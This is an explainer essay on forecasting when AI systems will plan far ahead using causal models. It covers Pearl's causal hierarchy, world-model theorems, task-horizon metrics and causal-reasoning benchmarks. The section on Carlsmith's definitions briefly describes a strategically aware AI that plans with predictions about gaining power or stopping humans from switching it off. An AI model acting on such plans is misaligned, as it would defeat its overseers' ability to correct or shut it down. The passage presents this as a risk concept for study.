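# When AI systems will be able to plan far ahead by reasoning about cause and effect

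## What is long-horizon planning by causal reasoning?

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for effects that will come only after many steps or a long time. A farmer does this when planting an orchard, as does a company that accepts three years of losses to enter a market. Planners use causal reasoning when they choose an action because of what it would cause, rather than because similar actions have usually coincided with good results. The open question is when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reliably compare options, predict what each would cause, and choose real-world actions whose benefits come much later.

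Companies already sell AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, use tools and react to the results. Both the amount of work people can safely leave to an agent and the harm it could do with a badly chosen goal depend a good deal on how far ahead it can plan well. No published forecast gives a date for exactly this ability. Forecasters date related milestones, some much narrower and some much broader, so readers need to know which milestone a date refers to before they can interpret it.

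### The parts of the ability

A small shop owner who wants to earn more over the year first needs to understand the situation, including the season, the stock, what the goods cost and what the shop across the road charges. The owner then thinks of options. Any option missed at this stage won't be compared with the others, however good the later reasoning is. Next, the owner predicts what each option would cause, compares the outcomes (for example, a certain £50 now against an uncertain £200 in December) and acts. When sales differ from the prediction, the owner works out why and revises the plan.

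An AI system needs the same parts. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including after its own actions. A causal model is more specific in that it represents what causes what, which lets the system predict the effect of changing something.

*Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan et al., 2025) divides the ability in a similar way for AI systems that interpret driving videos. Its "foresight intelligence" consists of modelling the situation, simulating what would follow, and judging the simulated futures against a goal. The paper separates this from deciding what the car should do next. Its list leaves out inventing the options, carrying out the plan and revising it. Revision may matter most over a long horizon, because even a good forecast will be partly wrong after six months.

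### Pearl's three levels

Whether planning is causal depends on how the planner predicts. The standard account of causal reasoning comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still presents the scheme in those words.

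Suppose the shop charges £12 in December and sells 100 units. In every other month it charges £10 and sells 60. December shoppers buy more whatever the price, and in any month charging £12 instead of £10 loses 10 sales.

**Association** is what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Pearl writes it P(y | x), the probability of y given that we have seen x. A delivery firm that sees a price of £12 on the shop's website can correctly expect sales of 100 units and choose a van accordingly. The firm doesn't set the price, so it doesn't need to know why high prices and high sales go together.

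**Intervention** concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable to a value. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" shows that x is set rather than merely observed. Suppose the owner considers charging £12 in June. The sales records suggest that the shop would sell 100 units, but it will sell only 50, because raising the price does not bring back December's demand. If the owner buys 100 units at £6 each, they cost £600, the 50 that sell bring in £600, and the other 50 stay on the shelf. An owner who predicts the effect correctly buys 50 units and makes £300, compared with £240 at the old price. Raising the price is still a good idea, but the sales records don't show the reason.

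More records of the same kind would not help. A second shop could have exactly the same sales history because its customers take a high price as a sign of quality, while December makes no difference to them. At that shop, charging £12 in June really would sell 100 units. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that observations are never enough to answer every question about interventions unless one adds assumptions.

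One such assumption is that only the season affects both price and sales. Pearl's method is then to work out sales at each price separately for December and the other months, and average the results, weighted by how common each kind of month is. In symbols, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is the season and the sum runs over the seasons. The method fails for this shop because the records contain no month other than December with a price of £12, so the owner has to experiment or use knowledge from elsewhere.

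**Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen. Pearl's notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′): the probability of y had x held, when in fact we saw x′ and y′. Say the shop charges £12 next December and sells only 85. Was the price to blame? *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) gives the computation in three steps:

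1. Abduction: infer from the outcome what was peculiar about the case. Something, perhaps snow, cost the shop 15 of its usual 100 sales.
2. Action: set the price in the model to £10 and leave the snow as it was.
3. Prediction: compute the result. If snow and price act separately, the shop would have sold 95.

The prediction for an ordinary December at £10 is 110 units, which is useful for planning but not for judging this particular month. At £10 the shop would have taken £950 this month instead of £1,020, so the owner should keep the price and attribute the shortfall to the weather. A planner therefore needs answers about interventions to choose an action, and counterfactual answers to learn correctly from a plan that goes wrong.

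In 2018 Pearl held that learning machines worked almost entirely at the level of association. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether this had changed, Pearl said it had. The limit to association applies to a system that learns from raw observations, but a language model learns from text, which contains other people's conclusions about causes. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a case from the book he wrote with Mackenzie, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on the same signal. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired. Pearl doubted that the ChatGPT of 2023 would apply the lesson to a new problem with the same structure.

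Pearl placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, at "level one and three-fourths". A program can learn from many games of chess that one move works better than another, but on Pearl's account this teaches it nothing about a move it has not tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has only tried separately. This is a serious problem for long plans, which nearly always combine steps that nobody has taken together before. Pearl's solution is a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which adapts well enough to a wide range of changes must in effect have learned one.

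### Carlsmith's definitions

The closest established description of the whole ability comes from the literature on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says a system does agentic planning when it uses a model of the world to make plans for achieving its objectives and then carries them out. The model must represent how actions lead to outcomes, and the system must use it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. Carlsmith's standard examples are of people, such as someone planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree.

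A system meets the definition, whatever algorithm it uses, if it fits this pattern closely enough for us to predict its behaviour from the pattern. DeepMind's MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. Pearl's remark about chess applies to a program that learns by trial alone, but one with a model of the game can assess moves it has never played. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify. Nor does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies. It carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but it is hard to tell whether it represents their distant consequences.

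A planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith uses the term APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware) for a planner that has strategic awareness and also outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.

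These definitions fit long-horizon planning imperfectly. Carlsmith says that an agentic planner's objectives need not be long-term, so a program that looks three moves ahead can count. Many long plans also don't require strategic awareness. An agent could run the shop very well for years without any idea of what would happen if it were switched off. Carlsmith was looking for the conditions under which a system might seek power, and he listed unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. The definitions do imply that a system must act on its predictions, not just make them, to count as planning.

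### Running time, task length and distant consequences

Reports about AI agents often conflate how long a system works, how long its task would take a person, and how far ahead the consequences lie. The best-known figure is the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

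An agent with a two-hour horizon typically works for less than two hours, because METR finds that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic noted, in a passage that the newsletter Latent Space reproduces, that METR's figure of about five hours measured the difficulty of a task, while the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds. An agent may also run for a long time without doing a long task. If it solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since no problem depends on the one before. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complicated program, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

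Task length therefore captures one part of long-horizon planning, the dependence of later steps on earlier ones, but not the delay before results are known. Suppose the shop owner considers cutting the price to £8 in November, hoping that new customers will return in December. If each pound off brings 5 more sales, the shop sells 70 units in November and earns £140 instead of £240. It recovers the £100 only if the cut also brings at least 17 extra sales in December, at £6 profit each. A person might decide in ten minutes and an agent in seconds, but nobody can check whether the decision was right until January. What counts as a long horizon also varies between fields. In the driving test of Gong and colleagues, it is 12 seconds.

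### Why reliability matters

A system that has done something once can do it, and for some work that is enough. When a computer can check a mathematical proof, one success in a hundred attempts is valuable, and the 99 failures use only computing time. Long plans in the real world seldom allow repeated attempts. The owner, for example, cannot rerun December.

Small error rates also accumulate. If a plan has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the plan succeeds about 82% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, about 98%. These figures assume that errors are independent and can't be corrected. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better, but one with a wrong causal model may do worse than its record on single steps suggests, because the same false belief can spoil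 every step that relies on it.

Requiring 98% success is realistic. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at that rate or higher, because reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. A 50% horizon falls far short of that, and it also doesn't show whether a user can predict which tasks the agent will complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a user can tell beforehand which tasks the agent will reliably complete, it is already useful for those tasks. If not, the user has to check every result, and for a plan whose results won't be known until next year, that check comes too late.

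### The milestones that forecasters date

Carlsmith's APS system is the only milestone with forecast dates whose definition mentions planning from a model of the world. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a milestone from surveys of AI researchers, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI would include long-horizon planning, but the planning could come many years earlier, since a system might plan very well and still need people for physical work such as loading lorries.

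The other three come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats them as stages in the automation of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the current wording for the Automated Coder. AI could reach that stage without much long-horizon planning outside software, and within software, tests show in minutes whether a change works. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closer to long-horizon planning because it also needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI extends the standard to nearly all mental work. The group's working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The remaining 5%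 might well include jobs that depend on judging what will happen years ahead.

| Milestone | Meaning | Overlap with long-horizon causal planning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power, plans from a model of the world, and understands what holding power would bring about | Planning from a causal model is part of the definition | Goals may be short-term; understanding of power is required |
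| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | "Every task" includes planning far ahead | Also requires physical work and low cost |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Large programs take many steps that depend on one another | Covers coding only, where feedback is quick |
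| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Choosing an experiment means predicting what it will lead to | Covers AI research only |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Takes in strategy, management and science | Sets a standard for results, whatever reasoning produces them |

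## Does a good long-range planner need a causal model of the world?

An owner who leaves a shop to an AI agent for a year may care only about the profit. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent can get good long-term results without a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Developers have since trained agents that learn which actions work without building an explicit model, and some of these agents handle a wide range of tasks. If this approach also worked for long plans, developers could skip the difficult job of modelling the world, and long-range planning might arrive sooner.

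Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that a good planner needs a model of its environment. The 2024 theorem covers agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The 2025 theorem covers agents that can achieve many different goals in an environment that stays the same. In both cases, an outsider could reconstruct a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Both theorems depend on conditions that real environments rarely meet in full.

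### Agents that cope with change

For the 2024 theorem, Richens and Everitt draw a decision as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph contains the agent's decision, the circumstances, and the utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is.

Suppose the shop owner orders either a large or a small batch of sandwiches each morning. A market in the square tends to fill the street, and the shop sells more sandwiches when the street is busy. The causal diagram has arrows from the market to the street, from the street to the profit, and from the order to the profit. On a busy day the large batch earns £60 more than the small one, and on a quiet day it earns £40 less.

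An intervention can fix a circumstance (close the market), shift it or reverse it, as long as the change doesn't depend on the other circumstances. It can also be a random choice between several such changes. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment, and who has to assess them well from the first day.

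An agent's regret is how much less its choices earn, on average, than the best possible choices would. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret stays below a small limit under every such intervention, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. Errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and with no regret the model is exact. This holds for almost all decision problems. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a circumstance that changes how much profits vary but never their average. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model contains the information an agent needs to keep its regret low.

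An illustrated Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition with the example of an owner trying to keep profit high through all kinds of disturbance. The owner has to know what affects profit, then what affects those things, and so on back up the causal graph.

The proof assumes that no single choice is best in all circumstances, since otherwise the agent could ignore the circumstances. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the circumstances on which the utility depends. Ordering sandwiches meets this condition because the order doesn't change how many people are in the street.

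### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an observer knows the profits above but sees only the owner's orders, and wants to find p, the probability that the street is busy when somebody opens the market.

Each morning there is a lottery. With probability q, somebody opens the market and the street fills or doesn't fill as usual. Otherwise the police close the street, and it is certain to be quiet. The owner knows q but orders before the draw. The large batch's expected advantage is

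q × (60p − 40(1 − p)) − 40(1 − q) = 100pq − 40.

The small batch is better until q reaches 0.4/p, where the two are equal. If the owner switches to the large batch at q = 0.5, the observer can conclude that p is 0.8.

The observer then repeats the exercise with the market shut. If the owner switches at q = 0.8, the street is busy with probability 0.5 when the market is shut. The market therefore raises the probability of a busy street from 0.5 to 0.8. If sunshine brought out both the stalls and the shoppers, and the market had no effect, opening or shutting it would not change the switching point. The owner's orders thus reveal a causal effect that sales records alone might not. Richens and Everitt's full proof applies the same method to one circumstance after another, starting with those closest to the utility.

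An observer can learn less from an imperfect agent. An owner whose regret may reach £4 a day could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 with the market open, so the observer's estimate of p would fall between 0.73 and 0.89. With the market shut, the estimate would fall between 0.45 and 0.56, so the market's effect would still be clear. If the regret could reach £15, the two ranges would overlap and the observer might miss the effect. Under the theorem, an imperfect agent's model can therefore omit weak causal links, but not strong ones.

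Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no circumstances, one of which caused the other. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference between its two options, the method correctly identified which circumstance was the cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Agents that achieve many goals

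In long plans, the planner's early actions usually change the later circumstances. For example, an owner might cut prices in November so that customers will return in December. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead included such actions from the start. Their environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state exactly and takes an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on that state and action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of every P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads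 to state s′.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by carrying out a ten-step repair or by finding an engineer. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time.

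Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box 70% of the time, and an observer wants to find that figure from the robot's choices. The observer sets a goal with two ways to succeed:

- press the red button, then make ten attempts to pick up a box, of which at most k succeed;
- press the green button, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

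The robot's first action shows which bet it has taken. Green is the better bet when k is 6, with a 65% chance of success, but red is better when k is 7, with 62%. A robot that always takes the better bet therefore switches from green to red at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 65%. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 69.5%. The observer gets the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

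Each attempt contains two sub-goals (getting into position and acting, then getting the stated result), and pressing the button adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. For the gripper, with P = 0.7, the bound gives these figures:

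| Greatest goal depth | Largest error if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible | Largest error if it succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 percentage points | No limit |
| 21 | 15 points | 46 points |
| 201 | 4.8 points | 14 points |
| 2,001 | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

Competence at depth 3 implies almost nothing about the agent's model, since its choices could fit any probability from 22% upwards. At depth 201, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 75%. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

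The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the better agent's error at depth 201 could be 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. This is a serious gap for long plans because a single rare disaster can ruin them.

### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

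Richens and colleagues also proved that this conclusion does not follow for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its first action. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how good it is. A shop owner who cares only about today's customers can choose the more attractive of two window displays without knowing whether it draws in 5% of passers-by or 50%.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so even perfect choices are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. This exemption doesn't apply to deeper goals, because the right bet depends on the probability itself. For example, an agent can't choose well between betting on "at most six out of ten" and "more than six" just by knowing which action is best.

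### Having a model and using it

The 2025 theorem shows that an agent's choices determine a model, but not that the agent uses one to make them, a limitation Richens and colleagues state explicitly. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, although looking up an entry isn't planning in any ordinary sense. No real system could store such a table for a complicated environment, so a capable agent probably has something more compact, but this practical argument isn't part of the proof.

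Their experiment leaves the same question open. They created random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. For goals up to depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience grew. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition, so the extraction can work in cases the proof doesn't cover. However, the researchers designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with one anyway.

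An agent can also know the effects of its own actions without knowing the full causal graph. Suppose the street outside the shop and the café next door are always busy at the same times. The owner might predict accurately how busy both will be after anything the shop does, without knowing whether the crowd fills the café or the café draws the crowd. But the owner would need to know this to predict how busy the street would be if the café closed. An agent that meets the conditions of the 2024 theorem must know it, because the café closing is one of the changes it has to cope with, but an agent that meets only the 2025 conditions need not. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

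Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, found that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, an agent's success at bets like the gripper's implies approximate knowledge of what its actions cause. That success doesn't generally imply knowledge of counterfactuals, unless each action has only one possible result. An agent could know exactly how often each price leads to a good month and still not know whether a lower price would have made a particular bad month good. So neither theorem guarantees that a planner can learn correctly from a failed plan.

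### Where real environments differ

Real planners can't see everything that matters. The shop owner, for example, doesn't know what the competitor across the road plans to do next month. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random. The extended theorem holds for agents that always succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

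This extension is weaker than it sounds, for reasons Cifuentes gives. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing it. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, it may succeed every time while knowing nothing about the hidden part. The goals also have no deadline. In the proof, the best strategy is to work out which bet is more likely to succeed, choose it, and then act at random for as long as it takes. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if delay were penalized, as it is in almost any real plan. Depth therefore measures the number of sub-goals but indicates little about how hard they are to plan.

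Real agents also perform unevenly. The 2025 theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, but GPT-5, for example, always failed at some of METR's tasks and always succeeded at others of similar length. Nayebi instead required good average performance across a set of bets, which is closer to what developers can measure. This weakens the guarantee, because the limit on the model's average error never falls below the agent's average shortfall, whereas in the original theorem deep enough goals make the error as small as one likes. If the agent does 10% worse than the best possible on average, its model could be wrong by 10 percentage points on average, however deep the goals are.

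The conclusion is weaker still for agents with narrow goals. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". For example, an agent that only writes software needs no model of shoppers, even if its programs take weeks to write.

Environments also change, sometimes permanently. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed probabilities and a way back from every state, but a bankrupt shop may never reopen. The 2024 theorem allows for change, but the agent has to know what changed. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing this makes the agent's job easier, so an agent that must discover the change for itself needs at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines agents that aren't given this information and must rely on their own experience. Anything they know about which environment they are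 in has to be in their memory.

When an environment violates one of the proof's assumptions, the proof no longer applies, but a planner may still need a model. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to demand even more knowledge than the simple ones they studied. They have not proved this, but it seems likely, since hidden and changing circumstances give a planner more to keep track of.

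### What this implies about dates

If the theorems hold even roughly outside their idealised settings, AI systems that get better at many kinds of long task must also be acquiring better models of the environments they work in. Progress on such tasks is therefore indirect evidence of progress in causal modelling, and the evidence extends further when the tasks are more varied. Success at longer programming tasks suggests that a system has a better model of software, but it is much weaker evidence that the system could predict the effects of a price cut.

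Neither theorem implies a date, because neither includes a term for computing power or calendar time. Both apply to any design, including systems built with an explicit model and those that learned one while training on something else.

Learning a causal model could be slow. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn one if its training data don't determine which model is correct. Developers then have to add experiments, assumptions or people's written knowledge of causes. In software, an agent can run an experiment in seconds. But Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn in advance how an environment behaves, an agent has to learn as it goes, no faster than the environment responds. An agent that had to learn about Christmas trade this way would get one trial a year.

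The 2025 proof also gives a reason to expect faster progress. It assumes only that the agent is competent at a small set of simple bets, yet the resulting model has enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Training on simple tasks could therefore produce planning abilities that nobody trained for directly. The agent would still have to search the model for a good plan, and in a large environment the number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step.

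## How well do today's systems reason about causes and consequences?

Language models correctly answer that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. A model may reach this answer by working out how mountains and air behave, or it may be repeating a statement from its training text. The difference matters for planning, because a plan can depend on effects that no text describes. Textbooks cover what a price rise usually does to sales, but not what it would do at one particular shop in June.

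In 2023, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from language models' answers to questions about cause and effect. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman and colleagues gave models the names of two variables and asked which was the cause. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements of both variables, while GPT-4 was given only the names.

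Zečević and colleagues, in *Causal Parrots* (2023), thought the names explained the success. Many sentences state what causes what, so a model that learns which words go together also learns which causes people mention with which effects. On this view, the model only repeats causal knowledge and stays at Pearl's level of association even when the subject is causation. Pearl, by contrast, thought the causal statements in text might help language models get past association.

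### Questions that memory can't answer

To separate reasoning from recall, researchers needed problems whose answers don't appear in any text. CLadder, a program Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates them. Each problem describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and poses a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. Some versions use nonsense words for the variables. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each problem contains everything a model needs, so the test covers calculation but not the harder job of working out the causal graph.

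In Corr2Cause, another test from 2023, a model reads a description that gives only the correlations among variables and decides whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then C must be an effect of both, because if C caused A and B, or passed A's influence on to B, A and B would be correlated too.

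*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports results for 17 models. The best had an F1 score of 33%, and GPT-4 did worse. (F1 is high only when a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones.) Training on examples raised the best score to 95%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 86% after training, but only 65% when the researchers reworded the questions and 47% when they renamed the variables. Renaming A as Z doesn't change the logic, so the model had learned much more about the wording than about causes.

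Scores on CLadder have risen steeply without special training. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,866 new questions generated by the same program. GPT-3.5-turbo got 56% right, GPT-4 71%, and GPT-5.5 95% when it could reason before answering. Clarke and colleagues still doubt that the newer models reason causally, because the questions contain clues to their answers. Many questions about an intervention give two probabilities, and the larger one nearly always indicates the answer. Relying on the larger probability would fail in the shop example, where sales are higher at £12 only because December is busy, but CLadder seldom includes such cases.

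The researchers tested how well such clues predict the answers by training a simple classifier on surface features, such as a question's length and its first two probabilities. It got 87% right without representing any causal graph. When the researchers deleted the graph and background from the questions, five leading language models' accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. CLadder questions have been public since 2023, so the models may well have picked up the clues in training.

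The scores by question type make this explanation less convincing for some questions than for others:

| Type of question | Simple classifier | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 97% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Whether two causes of a shared effect influence each other | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Which other variables to take into account | 62% | 92% | 92% |
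| Counterfactuals in which every outcome is certain | 49% | 94% | 93% |
| All questions | 87% | 95% | 93% |

The classifier does no better than guessing on the counterfactuals, so the clues it uses cannot explain the language models' scores of 93% and 94%. Subtler clues might, since small language models that Clarke and colleagues trained on 16,000 CLadder examples scored above 94% overall. But the questions about a shared effect are evidence against this. Their answers depend only on the phrasing (the answer to whether one cause affects the other is always "no"), and a model that had learned the program's patterns should have picked this one up easily. GPT-5.6 Sol still got 30% of them wrong. The small drop in accuracy from deleting the graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a person without the graph would also use the two probabilities.

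Clarke and colleagues then tested models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, using a prompt that asked for one-word answers. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. This supports their view that skill at CLadder doesn't transfer. But it is odd that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, given how much they differ elsewhere, and the prompt may be partly responsible.

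*CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in agents that do data science, and includes results for the newest generation of systems. In one comparison, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96% and GPT-5.5 had 81%. In another, their pass rates were 90% and 69%, and GPT-6 passed 87% of the questions on all three attempts. Three other systems had higher overall scores than GPT-6 in that second comparison.

### Open-ended what-if questions

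Real planning questions rarely come with a causal graph or a yes-or-no answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 questions closer to everyday speculation, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Because several answers can be reasonable, the paper grades the explanation. A program splits each answer into claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link between them, then scores the answer against a list of points a good explanation of that question should cover.

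GPT-5.5 did best of six models, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. All six scored higher on causal links in science and technology, where GPT-5.5 got 73, than on those in history and society, where it got 57. The most common fault in weak answers was naming a plausible distant consequence without explaining how the change led to it. Answers also drifted back to the real world, for example by assuming that smartphones had caught on in a scenario where they hadn't. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests this happens because training data mostly record what did happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

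These scores measure how coherent an answer is, not whether its predictions are true. The grader was GPT-5.4, which is closely related to the top-scoring model, although its scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.83, compared with 0.94 between two people).

Models can also be too cautious when they judge causal claims. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on 100 counterfactual claims, which they had to judge valid, invalid or dependent on further conditions. GPT-5.2 answered "it depends" 92% of the time and correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. The set is small, but this much caution would be a problem in planning, because a planner has to choose an action even when much remains uncertain.

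### Forecasting real events

Future events make a good test because no training text can contain the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems predict things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and this was the first time an AI had won.

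Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The best human forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

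The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on a separate test in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One objection is that some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a system can score well by staying close to that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. Following a well-informed price relies on association rather than causal reasoning,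 and it doesn't help with decisions for which there is no market.

An excellent forecaster may still be a poor planner. A forecaster estimates what will happen given everything visible today, while a planner needs a separate prediction for each option, and only the chosen option produces a result to check. Suppose 30% of shops that cut their prices in November close by spring, compared with 10% of other shops, and most of the shops that cut prices did so because they were already in trouble. A bank that hears of a price cut has reason to worry about its loan to that shop. But an owner who took the same figures as advice would keep prices high, even though cutting them may have saved a few of the struggling shops.

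Contests leave out other parts of planning as well. The organisers choose the questions, so entrants don't have to come up with the options, and the summer comparison covered only a few months. Good results in contests show that AI systems can gather evidence about the world and weigh it well. A planner needs that skill, but it also needs to know what its own actions would change.

### Choosing one step at a time

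An agent might predict consequences well and still choose badly if it doesn't use those predictions when it chooses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language-model agents have this weakness. In their terms, reasoning step by step means scoring each available action by how good it looks now and taking the best one, while planning means working out where each action leads before taking the first.

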